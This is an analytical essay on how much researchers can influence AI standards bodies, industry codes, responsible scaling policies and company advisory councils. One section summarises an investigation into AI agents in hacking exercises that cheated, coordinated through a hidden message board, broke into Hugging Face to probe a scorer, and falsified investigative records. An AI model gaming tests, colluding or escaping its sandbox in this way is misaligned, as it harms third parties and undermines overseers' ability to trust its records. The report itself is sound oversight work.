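Appia plans two layers of specifications, one for what a system must do and one for how an assessor evaluates it. Each company would show conformity only for the part it controls and pass that evidence on to its customers. The French technology site Clubic gives the example of a recruitment tool in which one firm builds the language model, another adapts it to judge candidates, and an employer's staff configure it. This saves a lot of duplicated testing, but a lenient criterion for the model would affect everyone further down the chain, including rejected candidates. Clubic reported that Appia had a workstream on the EU's AI Act from the beginning, and remarked drily that the presence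 of regulated model providers among the authors was being treated as a detail.

Members write the specifications in working groups that any member can join. There are steering, general and contributor members, and the steering committee will decide whether Appia develops its own certification schemes. Academia, government and civil society are to take part through an advisory board, which on Arnstein's ladder is placation unless its charter gives it some control over the text. The timing makes this worse, because the advisory board did not exist when Appia Foundation urged companies to join early. It told them that drafting was already under way and that the coming months would shape AI conformity for years.

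Nemko Digital's timetable listed the full white paper and detailed specifications for August 2026 and a conference or round table for October and November. New companies have joined, including OPAQUE (2026), a firm that sells confidential computing for AI, which joined in July. No one seems to have announced the advisory board's members by early December. Anyone invited onto the board should ask whether it will see drafts before the working groups settle them, and whether Appia will publish the board's advice.

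### The European committee for AI Act standards

JTC 21 is a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It is writing "harmonised standards" for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. Companies send many of the committee's experts, though they did not convene it.

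CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of who sits on their AI standards committee, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whose colleagues described them as members in posts, and found a few more through conference profiles. It identified 143 people and compared them with the members of three national committees that feed into the European one and do publish their membership.

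| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | – | over half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | over half | about 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | – | – |

The 55% consists of 54 people from corporations and 24 from consultancies. At least four worked for Microsoft at the time and four for IBM. Consultants don't have to declare whose interests they represent.

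An obvious weakness of the method is that consultants, unlike civil servants, have a good commercial reason to advertise their membership online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume a bias in who reports it. The sample is also incomplete. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) put the committee at more than 300 experts. If the total was 300, the 78 people identified from companies and consultancies made up 26% of the committee, but the full share from those groups could have been as high as 78%, depending on who the other 157 members were. The national lists are better evidence because they don't rely on self-promotion, and they support the same conclusion.

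The European Commission has given two different replies. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry was still the majority, which it called a functional feature of highly technical standards, and added that civil society was better represented than in standards for other safety laws. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that it had no official figures, but that a questionnaire launched in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform closed to the public, and the Commission didn't give a response rate or explain who counts as independent. If freelance consultants do, the two replies and the LinkedIn count may be roughly compatible.

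National delegations vote on the draft standards. Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions have a right under EU law to take part, but not to vote. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. This is less alarming because the rules bind a head of delegation to the position agreed by the national committee, though the same person may have done a lot to shape that position. An officer of one national committee, speaking anonymously, estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards.

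The dispute over quality management shows most clearly how drafters influence a standard. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already covered management systems for AI, and its editor, Marta Janczarski of Microsoft, was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. Large technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt it. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, objected that it dealt with organisations and their processes, while the AI Act deals with products. It also defined risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. One expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21 said nobody at the international level had challenged this definition until JTC 21 had to apply it under a law.

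After a delay of more than a year, the members agreed to go through the text line by line, and the Commission ruled that the international standard was unsuitable for this purpose. The company's draft still set the starting point, and stopping it took a long argument and a regulator with the power to refuse it.

Hallensleben (2025), in *Generative AI and international standardization*, wrote that standards draw legitimacy from consensus and from including everyone relevant, "although there are limitations in practice". Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to address those limitations with rules like those for its own expert groups, such as publishing affiliations and minutes. The Commission refused, arguing that the expert groups' ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and much of the expertise with them. That is a fair objection to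 the ban but not to publishing affiliations, which the Commission worried would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that important transparency issues remained, in a letter titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the case page, European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2025). Such a finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether the committee is balanced.

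### Two kinds of access to the EU code of practice

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as the product of a multi-stakeholder process involving independent experts, model providers, companies that build on their models, and civil society. This is accurate, but the participants had quite different access.

Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions at the start. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, wrote the drafts. Ordinary participants could comment on successive drafts and attend large working-group meetings. Providers of general-purpose models could do both, and also had dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs without the other participants.

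A rough calculation suggests how much this was worth. If 1,000 people were split evenly among the code's four working groups, each person would have about 29 seconds to speak in a two-hour meeting. In a two-hour workshop with fifteen companies, each company would have eight minutes to speak to the people writing the text, with no critics present.

There was a case for meeting the providers separately. They know what their own systems can do, they may not want to discuss security weaknesses in front of rivals and strangers, and the code would be of little use if none of them signed it. But a workshop about whether a test is feasible can easily turn into a negotiation over how strict it should be, and charities that aren't there can't answer the providers' arguments. In January 2025, before the code was finished, Corporate Europe Observatory expected the providers to do most of the work. That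 probably underrated the chairs, who did listen to others. On Arnstein's ladder, both the providers and the ordinary participants count as consulted, but the providers were consulted much better, and some ordinary participants withdrew because they thought their own access was so poor.

### Late invitations in 2026

In April 2026, thirty civil society organisations, including Access Now and Amnesty International, wrote to the head of the EU's AI Office to complain about delays in setting up the Advisory Forum, the AI Act's formal channel for advice from different interests. Applications had closed in September 2025. Seven months later, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, the Commission had announced neither the members nor a first meeting, and several requests for a timetable had produced too little information.

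Meanwhile officials were deciding how to apply the law, mostly in discussions between the AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states sit. Groups with contacts in Brussels could still contribute informally, which the signatories pointed out favours established organisations. Delay does little harm to a company with permanent lobbyists, but a small charity, the signatories added, can't plan its staffing or raise money for a forum with no start date.

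In July, more than thirty organisations wrote to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, about its new AI for Good Global Commission. They objected that the commission's membership and governance appeared to lack meaningful civil society and academic representation. ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* also criticises international AI bodies more generally for too often inviting such groups to observe, or to comment once the priorities are fixed. The signatories asked for places on the commission and offered to meet that week in Geneva. By contrast, they praised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for including them properly.

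### Remedies and what is known of their effect

Publishing drafts for comment is the remedy that takes the least effort, but it is also the easiest to weaken. CEN and CENELEC normally submit a draft standard to a public enquiry, then to a formal vote by their members. In October 2025 they decided to speed up the delayed AI standards, partly by having a small group finish the drafts. If the enquiry goes well, they will skip the formal vote and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), deal with any comments in the next version. A consumer group could therefore report a serious flaw on time and the standard could still take effect with the flaw in it. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

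Requiring a written answer to each substantial comment is better because it leaves a record of refusals, but it doesn't give all comments equal influence. US federal agencies have to consider public comments on proposed rules and respond to the significant ones. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee examined more than thirty such rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that business commenters influenced the final text while others did not. Businesses may have written more useful comments, but the right to an answer still did little for the other commenters.

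Balanced voting blocks limit how much influence an interest can gain by adding members. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers, each with a third of the votes. A timber company that recruits fifty allies gains no voting power outside its own chamber. The American National Standards Institute has a looser rule for accredited committees, under which no single interest should normally hold more than a third of the seats when the subject is safety.

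Voting blocks work only as well as the categories used to define them. For ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility, ISO sorted experts into six groups, including a catch-all for service, support, research and others that could include consultants with corporate clients. ISO had also decided beforehand that companies could not be certified against the guidance, so the balanced group never voted on that. Even when members have enough votes to block a text, they may still lack the time to write a better one, because the votes don't provide it.

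Funding participation does address the lack of time. The EU gives annual grants to the four organisations with a right to take part in standards work, averaging €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. The European Commission reports that the grants cover most of the organisations' costs and that their technical participation has grown. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the small-business organisation convenes the group responsible for risk management and quality management, a role about as close to the drafting as an outsider can get.

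There is much less evidence about how the money affects the standards themselves. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, but Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, wanted to wait for the votes before judging. The grants are also spread thinly across every product that European standards cover. The trade unions' share might pay for four specialists. One non-profit expert on JTC 21 needed nine months to get access to the documents.

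## Estimating what a member can change from inside

A member with a vote, access to the documents and enough paid time may still change very little. Whether a seat is worth taking depends on what the member expects to achieve, and people who favour joining often treat several different expectations as one.

### The case for engagement

The most ambitious claim is that members can write text that later ends up in law. While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung predicted that AI regulation would build on technical standards that private organisations had already written. They worried that lawmakers would overlook good safety practices if nobody had turned them into standards in time, and urged safety researchers to consider joining the committees. Anyone can test this claim afterwards by comparing the member's draft with the statute.

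A more modest claim is that members correct technical errors, such as a test that measures the wrong thing. Comparing two drafts is enough to check this. Companies often welcome such corrections, so they are easy to get, but for the same reason another competent member might have got them too.

Members may also see evidence that outsiders can't. This access is useful if they learn something important that isn't public and someone can act on it. If a member finds a serious weakness but isn't allowed to tell anyone who could fix it, the access hasn't done any good yet.

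The claim that a member keeps out something worse is much harder to test, because the worse thing never appears. A member can always imagine a weaker text or a more compliant colleague. Before joining for this reason, a researcher should write down what the worse alternative is and who is proposing it.

O'Keefe and colleagues also listed drawbacks. Industry employees are heavily represented in standards organisations, which raises the risk of capture, and safety researchers' time is valuable enough that they shouldn't reallocate it lightly. Cihon, whose own 2019 report had called for the same kind of engagement, replied that standards also have trouble influencing leading companies. They mostly spread the leaders' existing practices to other companies. That is useful, but in frontier AI the leaders are the companies whose conduct worries safety researchers most.

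### Counterfactual influence

A member's counterfactual influence is the difference between the result with them in the seat and the result with whoever would otherwise take it. It can be much smaller than one would guess from the number of their suggestions that are accepted.

Suppose a panel will decide whether a company must test its models before using them internally. A researcher thinks the chance that the panel requires testing is 40% if she joins, 35% if another safety researcher takes the seat, and 15% if a consultant with corporate clients takes it. By these estimates, joining raises the chance by 5 percentage points if she displaces the other researcher and by 25 if she displaces the consultant. If she thinks the two replacements are equally likely, her expected influence is the average, 15 points. She can make this estimate much better by asking the convenor who else is being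 considered for the seat.

The answer changes if researchers decide together. Suppose five candidates are equally good, and the chance of a yes is 40% whichever of them joins. No candidate changes that chance by joining if one of the others would otherwise take the seat. But if all five refused and the consultant got the seat, the chance would fall from 40% to 15%. An individual can therefore be right that joining makes little difference, even though the field as a whole could lose a lot by refusing, or have a lot to bargain with.

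If the researcher would otherwise have spent the time designing and publishing a better test, and the panel would have read the paper, she could have had some of the same influence without joining.

Nobody can observe what a replacement would have done in a member's seat, so estimates of what that member changed will always be guesses. A long, well-documented case at least shows where such guesses tend to go wrong.

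### Responsible scaling policies

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy in September 2023 after consulting several parties. In such a policy, a developer states which AI capabilities its safeguards can handle and when it would stop deploying or scaling up its models until those safeguards improve. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gave the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer can't reliably stop users from getting that help, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't protect the model's weights (the files containing the trained model) from theft, it must secure them as well as it can and stop developing models with such capabilities until its security improves.

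METR wanted each policy to specify the dangerous capabilities, the protections, the tests, the response if protections fell short, and how outsiders could check all this. It also proposed a flexibility clause. In some scenarios, a developer might keep scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, provided it told its employees, board and governments that doing so was no longer safe.

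Adoption was quick. Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, on 19 September, and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that "inspired our approach". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies covered deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but only nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

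#### The objection from risk management

Some people who were more worried about AI than most developers disliked scaling policies from the start. They argued in 2023 that the policies were poor risk management by the standards of other dangerous industries. A nuclear regulator sets a tolerable level of risk, such as one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation, and the operator has to show that the plant stays below it. A scaling policy instead starts from a capability that a test might detect. It doesn't have to state what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, so nobody can check whether the safeguards are good enough. The policies as proposed also didn't require a systematic search for hazards that nobody had thought of, although existing international risk management standards already covered much of this.

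The critics thought the flexibility clause would destroy the commitments, because every developer considers itself one of the responsible ones. They also objected that the name "responsible scaling" implied companies already knew how to continue safely. They expected companies to lobby for weak versions that officials couldn't tell from strong ones.

*RSPs are pauses done right* replied that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, while good scaling policies were concrete and a necessary first step. Other defenders called the policies a compromise with people who worried less about AI, and expected companies to improve their first versions faster than an industry-wide standard could change. Critics answered, with some justification, that the policies weren't much of a compromise because they accommodated only the less worried side.

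METR edited its proposal on 26 October 2023 to say that voluntary commitments will probably be insufficient, and that it does not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". According to a footnote, METR made the edit because some readers feared it would seem to be recommending the policies instead of regulation, or instead of an immediate pause if the world could achieve one reliably. So people without a seat got the text changed within a month. The edit changed how METR presented the policies but left the flexibility clause in place.

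#### Into law, and out of the policy

The main elements then became law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for all three laws.

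This is about the best result anyone could hope for from getting text adopted. But the California provision leaves developers to describe their own thresholds, and a duty to comply with their own frameworks is only as strict as those frameworks. The laws adopted the policies' form more fully than their promise to stop.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. In its first policy, it had written that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a public list of non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

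Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that it was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards intended for later models.

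Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They accept that rivals' behaviour creates a real problem and prefer honesty about this to a commitment the company wouldn't have kept. They point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They still worry, among other things, that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any transparency.

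The critics of 2023 had therefore identified the weak point correctly. When the commitment became hard to keep, Anthropic cited competition as a reason to give it up. The critics were less right that the policies were harmful by default. Anthropic says that having to comply with its own policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025 and kept them in version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but the filters exist, and some other companies have built similar ones.

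It is harder to judge how much of this METR caused. Anthropic's acknowledgement suggests that METR helped shape the first policy, particularly the tests for AI systems that could copy themselves and survive without help. But several companies had already promised the White House that they would test for self-replication, and a British minister and a California state senator were talking about responsible scaling by the time METR published. Some such framework would probably have appeared anyway. METR's contribution may have been to make it appear sooner and to tie safeguards to measured capabilities, which is still a lot for a small nonprofit, though METR evidently did not have enough influence to make the pause last.

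### What METR saw at OpenAI

The best recent evidence that access reveals things comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had publicly called for independent investigations of such incidents. On 29 July, METR agreed with OpenAI to carry one out.

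Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions the investigators agreed to answer, covering which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, and whether they concealed it or worked together. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the exercises had contributed.

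The investigators got about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

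They reconstructed the incident in detail. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but many had received exercises that couldn't be solved in the intended way. While looking for ways to cheat, they discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret code that counted as proof of success, but they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked, although OpenAI had never switched that check on.

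That corrected the public account. OpenAI had first reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that the agents broke in to steal solutions. The correction matters for preventing a repeat, because better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in. METR also found that about 7% of the agents had successfully falsified parts of the records that investigators would rely on, though only in small tests. An outsider probably could not have discovered either of these things.

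METR's complaints also improved its access during the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR noted in its draft reports that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR estimates that the final data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

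METR acknowledged that its analysis could still be wrong. The three-person team had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the attackers. These agents made errors that the team didn't catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR didn't notice them lying but was not confident it would have noticed if they had.

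The agreement imposed other limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which excluded a later compromise of its own systems. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR stated that the report noted any omission important to its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation.

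METR's caution may be a bigger worry than the redactions. In a footnote, METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it was aware the report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This affected its drafting and editing decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can still reasonably wonder how the tone would differ in a report by investigators who didn't need another invitation.

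The investigation is strong evidence that people inside see what outsiders can't. It provides little evidence on whether they can change what a company does next, because the agreement did not cover OpenAI's remedies.

### Forty initiatives in other industries

The evidence from older industries is more discouraging. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, spent ten years studying multi-stakeholder initiatives that set standards affecting human rights. It covered 40 international initiatives, including one in technology and others on products such as coffee, palm oil, toys and diamonds. Its researchers interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and observed some initiatives' meetings. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), its report on the research, concluded that these initiatives had failed as a way to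 protect people from abuse or hold companies accountable.

Of the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98% included both industry and civil society on it. Only 13% included any of the people the standards were meant to protect, such as farm workers, and none gave them a majority.

MSI Integrity gives several reasons why the civil society members couldn't do more. They generally needed a majority or a consensus to pass a major reform, so they had to win over some of the companies that the reform would constrain. They came from different backgrounds and spent much of their effort agreeing among themselves. The work was technical and slow, and delay used up their small budgets faster than the companies'. The need for consensus has the same effect as the low fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's model, because the existing practice continues if the members can't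 agree.

The resulting standards often sounded stronger than they were. More than half of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives encouraged or mentioned a living or fair wage, but only one required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date. Most initiatives did not require unannounced inspections, and almost a third had no procedure for victims' complaints. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effect on the people they were supposed to protect.

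MSI Integrity thought the initiatives were good places to learn, experiment and build trust. It also accepted that they could bring real improvements while a company was committed to change, but they had little power once that commitment ended.

Bennett Freeman, who had helped found or govern four such initiatives, disagreed in Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*. He argued that their founders meant them to provide an initial baseline where governments could not or would not act, not to replace governments, and that it is hard to demonstrate abuses that did not happen. Freeman was defending his own life's work, but his point about evidence is sound. The study has no comparison group of similar industries without an initiative. Continuing child labour in a certified industry therefore shows that the initiative didn't end the practice, but the initiative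 may still have made a difference. The study is much better evidence about why members struggle to pass reforms than about how much difference they make.

It probably applies unevenly to AI. A member who asks for a better test for deception may find that the company's own engineers want one too, but a member who asks the company to delay a profitable release is in much the same position as someone asking a clothing brand to pay more for shirts.

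### OpenAI's council on well-being

An advisory panel can't block a decision. OpenAI announced one in October 2025 to advise on how ChatGPT and its video app Sora affect people's emotions and mental health. Its members included researchers in psychology, child development and human-computer interaction. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings with the panel, but wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

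The council's members had some influence on details. OpenAI had already consulted several of them individually about parental controls. It says they helped it choose which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress. Their feedback also changed the tone of those messages, which has some value because a badly worded message could make a frightening situation worse.

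A harder test was "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. Council members had expressed strong reservations before they met the company's representatives in January 2026, where they learned that OpenAI was going ahead anyway. All of them opposed the plan, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. They warned that users could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT emotionally and that children could get access. At one point OpenAI's age-estimation system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and around 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week.

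In January OpenAI was ready to overrule the council, but in March it delayed the feature and then shelved it indefinitely, which was the outcome the council's side wanted.

It is not clear why the council's view prevailed. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) counts the advisers among those whose pushback led to the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* links the decision to the concerns of employees and investors, and mentions the council's opposition as an earlier event. There were also technical problems, and OpenAI said when it announced the delay that it was prioritizing other products. The council may have supplied arguments that employees and investors then used, or OpenAI might have dropped the feature without it. Publicity probably helped too, since newspapers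 reported one member's warning about a "sexy suicide coach" and so brought the advice to people the council would not have reached through its formal role.

### Signs to check after six months

Six months is usually too short for a standard to take effect, but it's long enough for members to find out whether the body takes their suggestions seriously. Members can judge their influence better if, before joining, they wrote a short prediction of what the body was likely to do without them. Otherwise they may credit themselves with everything that went well.

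A member can start by comparing the current draft with the one from before they arrived and marking the changes that they or their allies proposed. Changes to what a company must do should count for much more than changes to definitions and tone. Later versions can reverse a change, so those are worth checking too. Anthropic issued three further versions of its scaling policy in the three months after version 3.0, each with a marked-up copy that makes the edits easy to check. Where a body doesn't publish such copies, members need to keep their own.

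New tests are good evidence of a member's influence if the company runs them and has decided beforehand what result would make it act. Tests the company had already scheduled don't count, and a member can ask the engineers which ones those were.

A changed release is the strongest sign of a member's influence, but also the hardest to interpret, because several people may take credit when a company delays a model, restricts who can use it or adds a safeguard. The member should ask the staff who made the decision what they would have done without the advice. The staff may credit the advice out of politeness, so it helps to check records from the time, which might show that a launch date moved after a particular meeting. It is easier to interpret a record in which advice has never changed a release and the company has overruled unanimous advice more than once. In that case, more advice of the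 same kind will probably have no effect either.

The member should also count how many of the refusals came with reasons. "This test costs too much to run on every version" is a useful answer because the member can propose a cheaper test or ask for the cost. The member can't act on a reply that only thanks them for valuable input. If most refusals come without reasons, the member can ask for written reasons, by a set date, on the two or three proposals that matter most before deciding whether to stay another six months.

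## Estimating what membership costs in trust and independence

A company can ignore its advisers and still benefit from having them. OpenAI, for example, could keep telling parents and journalists that mental health experts were advising it, even while it was ready to overrule its well-being council. People who want researchers to stay out of industry-convened bodies worry that companies will use researchers' names this way. They also worry that a voluntary scheme weakens the demand for law, and that company money and access change which research gets done. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

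### Lending a reputation

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical principles or respected people to look responsible without changing its conduct or accepting binding rules. Metzinger used the term for the EU guidelines he had helped to write. To support this charge, a critic has to show that the body improves the company's image and that the company's conduct hasn't improved to match, but critics often show only the first. Elettra Bietti, in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), warned against the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics itself because companies misuse it.

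Experiments can test whether respected members raise trust, and the most useful one comes from Swiss environmental policy. In *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) showed 1,941 Swiss citizens pairs of policies for meeting a government target on either fossil-fuel investments or pesticides. The policies varied at random in who would choose the measures, whether firms would report publicly, who would check the reports, and when the government would impose binding rules if firms missed the target. Each person chose between two policies five times.

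| Who chooses the measures | How often people picked the policy |
|---|---|
| Firms only | about 32% |
| Parliament only | about 43% |
| Firms and NGOs | 52% |
| Firms and parliament | 53% |
| NGOs and parliament | 55% |
| Firms, NGOs and parliament | about 65% |

People had to pick one policy from each pair, so the average is 50% by design. The percentages show which arrangements people prefer, not the share who would vote for each.

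Adding NGOs to a group of firms raised its share by 20 points and put it ahead of an elected parliament acting alone. A promise of binding rules by 2025 added 18 points compared with no promise. Including NGOs therefore gained firms about as much public support as a near deadline for regulation, and it would presumably cost them a lot less. Kolcava and colleagues point out that, in people's choices, inclusive decision-making could compensate for weaker regulation. NGOs appealed most to people who cared most about the environment, who are presumably the most likely to press for stricter rules.

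This probably overstates how much one researcher's name helps an AI company. In the experiment, the government had already set the target and the NGOs shared in the decision, whereas many AI panels only advise. But people who see a headline about a company's new expert council may not check whether the experts have a vote.

Outside approval is worth most to a company that people distrust. *Third party certification, sponsorship and consumers' ecolabel use* found that independent certification made little difference to consumers who trusted an environmental label's sponsor. When the sponsor was a business they distrusted, environmentally minded consumers bought the certified products and avoided the uncertified ones. In survey experiments on global climate policy, *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* found that people responded more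 to changes in civil society's involvement than to settled arrangements. Legitimacy rose when civil society was brought in and fell when it was shut out. A convenor may therefore get much of the benefit in the weeks after it announces its members, before they have had time to change anything.

Joining can also deprive the public of a critic. *Public Opinion and the Legitimacy of Global Private Environmental Governance* (Neuner, 2020) reports experiments with 503 Americans in 2016 and 1,012 in 2018, using ISO's environmental management standards and the Forest Stewardship Council as examples. About 60% of those who read a basic description favoured such private bodies. Support fell by roughly six to eight points on a 100-point scale when participants read that politicians, activists or journalists considered the bodies undemocratic, although in the second experiment the criticism had no clear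 effect when it came from Republican politicians. Learning that the bodies made decisions largely without governments did not significantly lower support.

Those effects are modest, but they suggest that people don't object to private rule-making until somebody they listen to tells them there is a problem. If that person has joined the body and agreed to clear op-eds with it first, as the NIST consortium asks of its members, the warning may never come. However, the description given to Neuner's respondents mentioned NGO input alongside industry input, and they might have been more concerned about a body that companies ran alone.

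The public seems to object to unbalanced membership when it can see it. Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *Inequality in interest group involvement and the legitimacy*, report experiments in the UK, the US and Germany in which unequal participation between types of group reduced the legitimacy a government gained by consulting them. Even a decision that favoured the under-represented groups didn't make up for the loss. This reaction offers some protection against ethics washing, but only where the body publishes its membership, which CEN and CENELEC, for example, do not.

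Defenders of joining can fairly answer that some of the trust is deserved, and that trust can improve behaviour. Thrall (2021) argues that companies in initiatives with public partners gain some of those partners' legitimacy, which makes it less damaging for them to respond openly to accusations of misconduct. A company that feels less exposed may well be franker, but it may also find that it can get away with a worse answer.

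Consultation alone is weak evidence that a body has earned trust. *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (van der Ven, 2022) found that 92% of 7,945 public comments led to no observable change, and that standard-setters were more likely to accept comments that weakened a standard.

A reputation is also harder to replace than expertise. Suppose a famous researcher and a little-known one would find the same faults in a testing protocol. If the famous one takes the seat, the protocol is no better, but the company gains much more trust. The researchers companies most want to recruit therefore have more reason than others to hesitate, unless their fame lets them win changes that a less prominent colleague could not.

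### Weakening the demand for law

A voluntary scheme might reduce support for legislation even if no respected outsider joined it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this on three groups that ask for environmental rules: voters, government officials, and activists recruited with help from Audubon, a bird conservation organisation. Relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

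Most voters have little time for environmental policy, so it isn't surprising that they were persuadable. The results for activists and officials are more worrying, because one would expect them to notice that a programme is weak.

The reaction can be reasonable. Suppose a law would prevent harm worth 50 and cost the public 35 to run and obey, for a net benefit of 15. Then companies voluntarily prevent harm worth 20, at no cost to the public. The law would now prevent only another 30 at a cost of 35, so a sensible voter would stop supporting it. The public is slightly better off in this example, gaining 20 from the voluntary scheme instead of 15 from the law alone.

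Now suppose the scheme prevents harm worth 5, but people believe it prevents 20. The law would add 45 and be well worth its cost, but people think it would add only 30, and they still drop it. They end up preventing harm worth only 5. A respected member can therefore do real damage by helping people overestimate the scheme, even without making it any worse.

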